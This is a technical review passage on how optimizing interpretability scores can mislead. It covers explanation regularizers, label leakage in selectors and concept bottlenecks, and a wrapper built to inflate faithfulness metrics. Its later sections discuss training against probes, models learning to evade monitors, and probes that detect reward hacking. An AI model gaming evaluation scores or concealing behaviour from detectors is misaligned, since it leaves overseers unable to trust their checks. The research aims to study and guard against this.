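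The most demanding check is worst-case ablation, in which an adversary chooses what to remove. This can expose parts whose effects cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires the output to stay the same when any combination of supposedly unimportant parts is partly or fully removed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 active parts. An average of 205 mattered for each token. During training, they tested removing random combinations of the other parts and searched for the most damaging combinations.

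The table shows how far the finished model's outputs could still be pushed from the original's, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical outputs.

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even a method trained against such attacks therefore fails if the search is long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a faithful explanation has to survive every attack, since an adversary can break even a correct circuit by exploiting small irregularities. In this evaluation, the adversary had to use the same choices for a whole batch of inputs, which made it harder to exploit the quirks of any one input. Researchers who use this check should fix the number of search steps in advance and attack competing circuits equally hard.

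## Training on explanation quality

Researchers can also score explanations directly and train a model to improve the score, using a loss of the form

prediction loss + λ × explanation penalty

A larger λ gives more weight to the explanations and less to accuracy. Most of the explanations in this section identify the parts of an input that mattered for a prediction, and most of the models are small classifiers.

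### Three explanation penalties

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, explain a prediction by its input gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes. An expert first marks inputs that should be irrelevant. The penalty is

Σ [A × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂x]²

The outer sum covers every input x of every training example. A is 1 if the expert marked that input and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The penalty is meant to stop the model from relying on the marked inputs while leaving it free to use the others.

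One test of this used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. Penalizing the gradient on the patches raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

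The test accuracy is separate from the penalty, and it rules out the possibility that the network avoided the penalty while still relying on the shades. The training images contained only ten shades, so a network could have a gradient of zero at each of them and still give a different answer for each. It would incur no penalty, but the random shades in the test images would cause it to make errors.

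In *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), Wu, Hughes and colleagues aim for networks that people can simulate by hand. During training, they fit a decision tree to the network's predictions and penalize the tree's average path length, the average number of yes/no questions needed to reach an answer. Path length doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so they train a second network to estimate it from the weights and add the estimate to the loss.

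They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On data from sepsis patients, when the trees had path lengths of 2 to 10, their models had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than models with standard weight penalties. But the tree and the network gave different answers on 7 to 19% of test cases, depending on the task, and the network's behaviour in those cases could be complicated without making the tree any longer.

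The main evidence that people can simulate these networks is the path length itself, which the training minimized. Wu and colleagues also showed two trees to an expert on sepsis treatment, who found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The expert found the tree for deaths in hospital harder to accept, since it gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. These comments don't show whether anyone could predict the network's outputs. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) extends the method to problems where a single tree fits badly, using a separate tree for each of several predefined kinds of input.

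Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, work with explanations that approximate the model f near an input x by a linear function g. They use two scores, and lower is better for both:

fidelity error = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over points x′ near x

instability = average squared distance between the explanations at x and x′

The main penalty approximates the fidelity error. It takes random points near each training example, fits a linear function to the model's outputs there, and measures the remaining error. If the outputs at three equally spaced points are 0, 3 and 0, the best line is flat at 1, and the mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3, or 2. Outputs of 0, 1 and 2 lie on a line, so they leave no error. The penalty therefore pushes the model to behave linearly around each example. A second version, for stability, discourages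 the model's output from varying much near each example.

On test data, the fidelity penalty usually improved both scores by more than 25%, and often by more than 50%, at about the same accuracy. To check whether people benefited, Plumb and colleagues asked online participants to raise a model's house price estimate to a target by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation at each step. The 54 participants in the analysis needed an average of 8.00 changes with the regularized model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. The regularized model's explanations were rated more useful by 28 participants, and the ordinary model's by 11.

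The experiment provides a check outside the score, but the two are closely related because both depend on how well an explanation predicts the effect of a change. Some participants preferred the ordinary model because they could reach the target quickly. Plumb and colleagues think its erratic price changes sometimes landed in the target range by luck, so the number of steps may understate the benefit of accurate explanations.

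### The same outputs with different explanations

Optimizing explanations is risky because a model's explanations can change greatly while its outputs barely change. Suppose a model outputs 3x, so its gradient is 3 everywhere. Subtracting 0.001 × sin(3,000x) changes the output by at most 0.001, but the gradient becomes 3 − 3cos(3,000x), which is 0 at x = 0. An explanation based on the gradient at that point would give x no importance, even though the model depends on x as much as before.

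The two models have nearly the same prediction loss, so training can favor whichever has the better explanation score, even if its complexity is only hidden. In this example, fitting a line over a wider range would reveal the hidden complexity, because the line's slope would still be about 3.

Sometimes the explanations differ because the models work differently. Ross and colleagues trained series of models, penalizing each model for using the inputs that had mattered most to earlier ones. On several data sets, accuracy stayed high even though the models relied on different inputs. A new explanation can therefore reflect a change in how the model works or a change in the explanation alone, and accuracy on ordinary data may not show which.

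Testing a model over a wider range of inputs also has a weakness, because the altered inputs may not resemble real ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited the unrealistic inputs that LIME tests to build a classifier that relies on a sensitive feature without LIME revealing it.

### Raising faithfulness scores without changing the explanations

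Hsia and colleagues used the same weakness to inflate two common faithfulness scores for explanations that highlight words in a text:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text

Confidence is the probability the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. Higher is better here for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though the original definition of sufficiency has the opposite sign. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

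The researchers trained a detector to recognize whether an input was a full text, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. They then put a wrapper around the model:

- For a full text, the wrapper returns the model's usual output.
- For highlighted words alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the label they were chosen to explain.
- For the remaining words, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

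In the example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although the prediction and the highlighted words stay the same. The table shows results on film reviews for three methods of choosing the words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sufficiency | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
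| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The two scores can't add up to more than 1, so these results are close to the maximum. Sufficiency barely moved because the model was already confident when it saw only the highlighted words. On a set of yes/no questions, average sufficiency for the same three methods rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and comprehensiveness from 0.06 to 0.68. The models' performance on the full texts did not change on either data set.

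Even randomly highlighted words can score well this way. On a reading comprehension dataset, their combined score was 0.47 with the wrapper, while the best of the three ordinary methods scored 0.11 without it.

Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper deliberately and didn't test whether ordinary training would produce something similar. It might, because a loss that includes comprehensiveness rewards low confidence on texts with missing words, whatever causes that low confidence. One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, so that such texts are no longer unusual, but the scores then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

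### How a selector can leak the label

Some methods train two networks together. A selector chooses a few parts of the input, and a predictor predicts the label from those parts alone. The loss rewards correct predictions and short selections, and the selection serves as the explanation. If the predictor does well, the selected parts seem to contain the evidence.

They may contain none. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and every review contains the words "the" and "of".

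1. The selector processes the whole review and classifies it as positive or negative.
2. It passes on only "the" if the review is positive, and only "of" if it is negative.
3. During training, the predictor learns that "the" goes with positive labels and "of" with negative ones.
4. The predictor is now as accurate as the selector, and each explanation is a single word.

The choice between two meaningless words carries one bit, which is enough to encode a binary label. Leakage-adjusted simulatability deals with a similar problem in written explanations.

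*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that the loss favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The paper also showed that an existing method, L2X, could classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. Each image has 784 pixels, so the position of the selected pixel can easily indicate which of the ten digits the image shows.

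A selection can also omit an important feature while showing other relevant ones. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, doctors use the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, to decide which test matters for a patient with chest pain. Heart imaging is informative if the level is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which test to pass to the predictor. The predictor can then infer the level from which test it receives, without troponin ever appearing in the explanation.

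Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, proved a more general result about the usual loss, which adds a penalty for each selected feature and replaces the others with a fixed value such as zero. It applies to features that matter only through the range they fall in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of different drinks in cold and warm weather:

| | Intended selection | Selection with leakage |
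|---|---|---|
| Cold days | temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | temperature, coffee, hot chocolate |
| Warm days | temperature, coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | coffee, iced coffee, iced tea |
| Average number selected, if half the days are warm | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The predictor can treat a missing temperature as warm, so its predictions are as good as before, and the loss is lower because the selection is shorter. The general proof changes the intended solution in the same way. The selection leaves out the feature whenever its value falls in one of the ranges, and the predictor treats a missing value as being in that range.

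The theorem shows only that a better-scoring solution with leakage exists, but in the team's experiments training often found one. They used artificial data in which the sign of one feature determined which others mattered, so a selector could omit that feature half the time without losing accuracy. The feature was important on every input, but INVASE, an existing method, selected it at a median rate of about 51%, and L2X at about 58%.

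#### Remedies for selector leakage

Jethani and colleagues train the predictor separately, on inputs with randomly hidden features, so it can't learn the selector's code. They use the same idea in EVAL-X, a test of how accurately a separately trained model predicts the label from the selected features. In the film example, this model would do no better than guessing, because "the" and "of" are equally common in positive and negative reviews.

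Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace unselected features with random values drawn from the data, so that the predictor can't easily detect which ones were replaced. Both remedies raised the median selection rate for the hidden feature to 100%. But preventing this leakage doesn't guarantee a correct selection. When Ellinson and colleagues generated similar labels from real, highly correlated credit data, 28 to 39% of the features their method selected were irrelevant.

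Hsia and colleagues also found a way around EVAL-X. Using only the model's predicted label, they highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The separately trained model was 83.7% accurate with 10 words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the original model. The researchers count a drop of more than 10% as a sign of a code, so these explanations pass.

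In a sense the test works as designed, since words such as "great" are evidence that a review is positive. But the method chose them without any information about how the model reached its prediction. EVAL-X therefore measures whether the selected words support the label, not whether the model used them.

### Leakage through concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whiskers and a tail, and then uses only those predictions to choose a label, such as "cat". The training loss penalizes errors in both the concepts and the label. Many of these models choose the label using soft values, such as a 0.83 probability of whiskers, instead of a yes or no.

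Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft values can carry much more information than the named concept. Their model predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%.

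The extra information comes from small differences between the probabilities. For example, a model might give a nine a 2% chance of being a four, because the two look alike, but give a zero only a 0.1% chance. This difference helps identify the digit. Anyone who took the concepts at face value would conclude that being a four or a five helps predict the answer, even though the data contain no fours or fives.

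This happened even though the team had trained the concept predictor first, without the odd/even labels. Training both parts together can further encourage leakage. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were true, but the model had places for only two of them. The correct values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its values for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

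Two other remedies also failed. The team added an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot didn't reliably represent it. Training the concept values to be uncorrelated didn't keep them separate, because uncorrelated values can still share information. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

Rounding each value to yes or no removes most of the opportunity for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested concepts that were uninformative by design, and rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models that learn concepts independently of the task and round them have no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found, however, that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts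 can together reveal a lot about an image. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Each rounded value carries only a yes or no, but many of them together can still identify an input in ways that have little to do with what the concepts mean.

Mahinpei and colleagues also see soft values as useful for checking whether the list of concepts is complete. If a model predicts much better with soft values than with rounded ones, the list probably lacks something needed for the task.

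### Penalizing side channels

Because a fixed list of concepts limits accuracy, some models add a side channel that carries other information from the input to the label. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on the side channel. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same when they replace the side channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the input.

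If 600 of 1,000 test predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but its formula gives a margin of about 4.3 points on either side.

To raise the score, Debot and Marra penalize the difference between the model's predictions with and without the side channel. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the concepts and on how it combines them. In one of their tasks, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits, which are enough to determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy still relied on the side channel. With the penalty, models that could combine concepts flexibly did not rely on it and remained highly accurate.

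Models that could only add up weighted concepts could not be both accurate and independent of the side channel, a part of the model that nobody can read. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts gives their exclusive-or in all four cases, but a side channel can supply the missing combinations, such as "the first but not the second". In this situation, making the model's last step simpler to read makes the model depend more on the side channel.

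On photographs of celebrities, where the concepts don't contain everything the task needs, a stronger penalty generally lowered accuracy, though the drop can be small. The most accurate model of the weighted-sum type scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted weight from the side channel to readable concepts such as grey hair.

### What distinguished the regularizers that helped

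The penalties of Ross, Plumb, and Debot and Marra all have some support from evidence other than the optimized score. Debot and Marra found that correcting a model's concept values by hand improved its accuracy more when the model had been trained with the penalty. A model penalized for using its side channel could move the same information into soft concept values, where the score would not count it. To prevent this, Debot and Marra rounded the concepts and kept errors on the final label from influencing how the model learned them.

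Plumb and colleagues made it hard for a model to satisfy the fidelity penalty through tiny fluctuations in its output. In training, they sampled random points around each example with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for scoring. They also scored the models with two explanation methods, LIME and MAPLE, instead of the simplified one in the loss, so a model that had learned to satisfy only the training penalty would probably have scored poorly.

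Ross and colleagues' penalty had a different advantage, because the experts' marks gave the network information that the training data lacked. Marking images can take a lot of work. In an artificial task with two equally good rules, switching the network from one rule to the other required marks on about 5% of the training images, or on only 50 images if every training step included some of those 50. Choosing λ is also hard, because accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide if those data contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ so that the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss.

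The selector methods lacked these protections, since the network that produced the explanation and the network that judged it could adapt to each other. Both remedies for selector leakage work by preventing this adaptation.

But these successes come from small models and mostly simple data. The house-price model in the user study had 11 inputs. Plumb and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't protect explanations against deliberate attack or stop them from making people trust a model too much.

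## Deciding whether to optimize a score, and how hard

Optimizing a score improved explanations in some of the experiments above and improved only the score in others. The result depends largely on what kind of error the score contains and how hard the score is optimized.

### Choosing the highest score

A score can mislead even if nobody trains anything to raise it. Suppose a researcher picks the item with the highest score, and each score is the sum of two independent parts:

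score = property + error

A score can be treated as the sum of the property it measures and independent luck. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, an item that scores 3 above average is expected to be only 1.5 above average on the property, with luck accounting for the rest. With other variances, the 3 is multiplied by the score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from the property. A reliability of 0.8 would give 2.4.

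Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Choosing by score can still be useful. The table shows the average result of picking the top-scoring item when the property and the error each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Items to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's property | Best property in the set |
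|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In larger sets, the highest-scoring item has a more inflated score, but it is also better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this inflation as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the expected property from the score. The correction can change which item to pick if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a latent that scores 3 with a reliability of 0.5 has an expected property of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with a reliability of 0.8 has an expected property of 2.0.

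Choosing from more items can do harm if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the property's, the items at the very top get worse as their scores rise. Suppose a score is exact for most latents, but a fault adds between 10 and 100 to the scores of one latent in 1,000. The highest-scoring of 10 latents has an average property of about 1.5, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 is almost certainly faulty, and its property is close to average.

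The error may also depend on the property. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) covers this case by dropping the assumption that the two are independent. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the property and a correlation of −0.6 with it, items with higher scores have slightly less of the property on average. Chanin's synthetic test found that a real score, SCR with 500 latents removed, ranked dictionaries backwards.

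### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other mechanisms, which often occur together.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the score beyond the range in which it tracked the property. This may happen because the measure was always a rough approximation or because conditions change, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure. For example, sparser dictionaries are often easier to read, but pushing sparsity further leads to absorption. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sudden. Researchers can reduce the risk by staying within the range where they have checked the score against something else.

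In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the property it is meant to measure, as when a teacher alters grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that contain more information, which makes them both longer and better. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a simple mechanism should have a small circuit, but pruning the circuit doesn't make the model's mechanism simple.

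Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals acts on the measure. For instance, a company that knows which score an auditor will use can pick the dictionary that scores best. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive itself creates the problem, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The selectors that leaked labels did something similar without any intent, because the loss rewarded leaking. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a measure strategically, but warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

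### Four levels of pressure

The same score can be safe for one use and unsafe for another. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds of pressure are:

| Use of the score | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished models | which existing model people use | picking one of ten SAEs |
| Tuning hyperparameters | which models people build next | 256 pruning runs to find a small circuit |
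| Reinforcement learning | the weights, by making high-scoring outputs more likely | rewarding a model for a probe's approval |
| Gradients through the score | the weights, in the direction that raises the score fastest | adding class selectivity to the loss |

Researchers who use a score to choose among finished models can still be fooled by luck, but the models won't have adapted to the score unless their designers knew about it. Tuning is riskier because each round builds on whatever scored well in the last. Reinforcement learning can exploit a flaw in the score only after the model produces an output that benefits from it. A gradient shows how to change every weight to raise the score, so training can move towards a flaw that trial and error would rarely find.

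This order is only a rough guide, since a very long search can exert more pressure than a few steps of reinforcement learning. AI systems now make long searches easy. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Anthropic's model Claude to improve SAEs on a synthetic benchmark. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching supervised classifiers. The latents' directions still matched the true features much less well than such a score would suggest. But because the benchmark had known features, the researcher could tell that the latents were firing in the right places. After an equally long search on an autointerp score, a researcher would have no such assurance.

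### The debate about using interpretability in training

Whether to apply the stronger kinds of pressure became a public dispute in 2026. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had compared interpretability to medical scans in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see whether it is working. Developers could likewise examine a model's internals, adjust its training and examine it again, but the second examination is informative only if the training hasn't interfered with the method used to examine the model.

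#### Goodfire's proposal

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using interpretability during training too, to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and choose what to keep. For example, text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate teaches a model both maths and the voice. A developer could use SAE latents to see how much the text would strengthen each, then keep the maths and discard the voice. McGrath reports that simply blocking the pirate directions fails because the model finds another way to learn the voice. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training process.

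McGrath also finds most interpretability benchmarks unconvincing because they measure proxies with no clear link to outcomes that matter. The alternative is to judge a tool by whether it makes training produce the desired result. This test is closer to a real purpose, but it measures control, and a tool can provide control without providing an explanation people can follow.

In Goodfire's main test case, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false statements by the language model Gemma-3-12B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some probes flagged doubtful claims, which Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were the reward in reinforcement learning. The team computed the scores on a frozen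 copy of the original Gemma, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect them directly.

The trained model made 58% fewer false statements than the original model when it ran with the probes and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model's later statements more accurate. With the same probes and corrections but no training, the original model made around 31% fewer false statements, so much of the benefit doesn't require training on the probes.

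Several checks outside the reward support the result. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't just learned to say less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same, and the largest drop was 2 points. In 1,000 blind comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained model's answers won 50.9% of the time. The reward probes were equally good at selecting good corrections when applied to the trained model and to the original.

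However, the checks share a weakness because Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so a mistake it makes consistently could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also accept that further optimization might teach the model to evade the probes. The method is attractive because computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

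#### The objection and McGrath's replies

Byrnes (2026) quotes two warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

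The objection is mainly that interpretability should be a held-out test. If developers train only on a model's outputs, they can still check the internals for bad causes behind good outputs. If they also train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, they can't tell whether the problem is gone or just harder to see. In the discussion under *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, one critic argues that the training pressure moves to the parts of a model that nobody fully understands.

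McGrath agrees that this is a tension and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs. Testing happens less often, so developers can use tools that need much more compute, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. But McGrath acknowledges that tools based on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts may fail together, which limits how independent the two sets can be. In a later exchange, McGrath endorses using these techniques in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, only if there is a strong solution to this problem.

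#### The case for research

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should find out how serious the problem is. All training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda adds that if one tool stops working, others may still work, and that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable final test.

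Critics reply that developers will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it does harm. That is a good argument for deploying these methods cautiously, but it also supports Nanda's call for research, because experiments are how researchers would show the harm.

Byrnes accepts the objection for straightforward versions of the technique in language models, but defends a different design modelled on the brain. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so their internal reward seems to depend on their beliefs. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain keeps beliefs and desires separate and learns them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that produced it. A model with the same separation would get no direct training signal to disguise its beliefs.

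Byrnes later added a correction that if such a system happened to deceive people in a way the detector missed, the reward would still make it do so more often. Byrnes considers the design much less obviously doomed than the ordinary one, though not safe. The design also depends on separating beliefs from desires, which language models don't do.

By July 2026, the dispute had narrowed. *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* rejects a blanket ban but says developers must keep some validation measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on. Measures can be correlated because they share blind spots or because optimizing one degrades the other. McGrath and the critics would probably accept this condition, but they disagree about whether existing tools are different enough to meet it, which experiments can test.

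Developers can also use a detector without putting its score into the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to earn its reward. Developers could pause training when a probe fires and fix the faulty task. This puts less optimization pressure on the probe than rewarding the model for not triggering it, but some pressure remains if developers keep changing the tasks until the probe stops firing.

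### Training for readability and training against a detector

The debate is mostly about training a model not to trigger a detector. Training a model to have sparse weights or a short decision tree is different, because the loss measures only the model's structure and doesn't reward hiding any particular behaviour. The main danger there is that the model's complexity is disguised, so researchers think they understand more than they do.

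A comment on Byrnes's essay describes another way to train for readability. An AI system improves by rewriting its instructions in plain English, while its weights stay fixed. The instructions work only if the model can follow them, so people can probably read them too. The process doesn't penalize suspicious instructions, so it creates no incentive to conceal them. People read the final instructions and decide whether to use them.

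A model trained against a detector can lower its penalty either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it in ways the detector misses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) warns that a monitor may become unreliable once it is a training target, and the experiments reviewed in *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* include both that outcome and successful training. Developers should therefore never train on their only tool for checking a dangerous behaviour. Training for readability needs less caution, if researchers test the result with a different measure from the one they optimized.

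### A protocol for choosing among ten dictionaries

Suppose a company wants to flag legal advice in its customer-service model's replies and has trained ten SAEs. The numbers below are invented.

The team starts by stating its purpose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring progress by results on concrete problems. Here, the team needs a latent that fires on most legal advice, and reviewers need to understand what it will flag. It doesn't matter how well the latent steers the model.

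The team then chooses one score to optimize, the recall of each SAE's best latent when 1% of other replies trigger a false alarm. It selects the latents on one set of replies and measures recall on another, because otherwise a larger dictionary would have an advantage just from having more latents to pick from.

The held-out score should differ in kind from the score being optimized. Autointerp would be a poor choice because, like recall, it depends only on when a latent fires. The team instead measures how much legal advice decreases when it switches the latent off, which also depends on the latent's direction. It runs a final test only on the SAE it selects, asking reviewers to predict what the latent will flag. If a team can't find a held-out test that differs in this way, it should use the score only to choose among finished models.

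As a random baseline, the team trains an SAE with a frozen random encoder. It also writes down a stopping rule before seeing any results. It will choose once from these ten SAEs, taking the one with the highest recall among those whose held-out score clearly beats the baseline. A team that was also tuning its SAEs would need to set a maximum number of rounds, and should stop sooner if recall improves by less than the noise in its measurement or the held-out score falls.

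| | Recall | Expected recall | Reduction in legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.86 | 0.84 | 4% |
| SAE B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 31% |
| Average of the ten | 0.78 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Random encoder | 0.70 | | 3% |

The ten recall scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the reliability is 1 − 0.02² / 0.04² = 0.75. SAE A scores 0.08 above average, so its expected recall is 0.78 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.84. This is still the highest of the ten, but switching off A's latent has hardly more effect than in the random baseline, so the rule selects B, which has the next-highest recall.

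Next, the team checks where complexity could have moved. It reads the legal advice that B's latent misses and finds that most of it is about tenancy, which has its own latent. This looks like absorption, so the monitor needs both latents. The team also checks the weak activations of B's latent and whether its description has turned into a list. Adding the tenancy latent is further optimization, so the team measures recall and false alarms again on new replies. Finally, it runs the test with reviewers and reports every score for all ten SAEs and the baseline, and the number of variants it tried.

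| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name the purpose | scores that are irrelevant to it | needs that nobody foresaw |
| Optimize one score | trade-offs that a weighted average would hide | whatever the score leaves out |
| Hold out a different kind of score | gains that exist only in the optimized score | flaws that both scores share |
| Include random baselines | high scores without any understanding | explanations that beat the baseline but are wrong |
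| Set a stopping rule | a search that continues until something passes by luck | flaws that one round is enough to exploit |
| Inspect where complexity could have moved | known hiding places, such as more specific latents | places where nobody thinks to look |
| Report all scores | selective reporting | errors common to every score |

The held-out score is a useful check only while it has little influence on which SAE the team chooses. Suppose a useless SAE has a 10% chance of passing the held-out test by luck. If the team tries 20 useless SAEs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Retesting on new data would catch most of these lucky passes, but not an SAE that passes because the score itself is flawed. Teams should therefore record every time they consult a held-out score. Once it has influenced several choices, they should treat it as another optimized score and hold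 out a different one.
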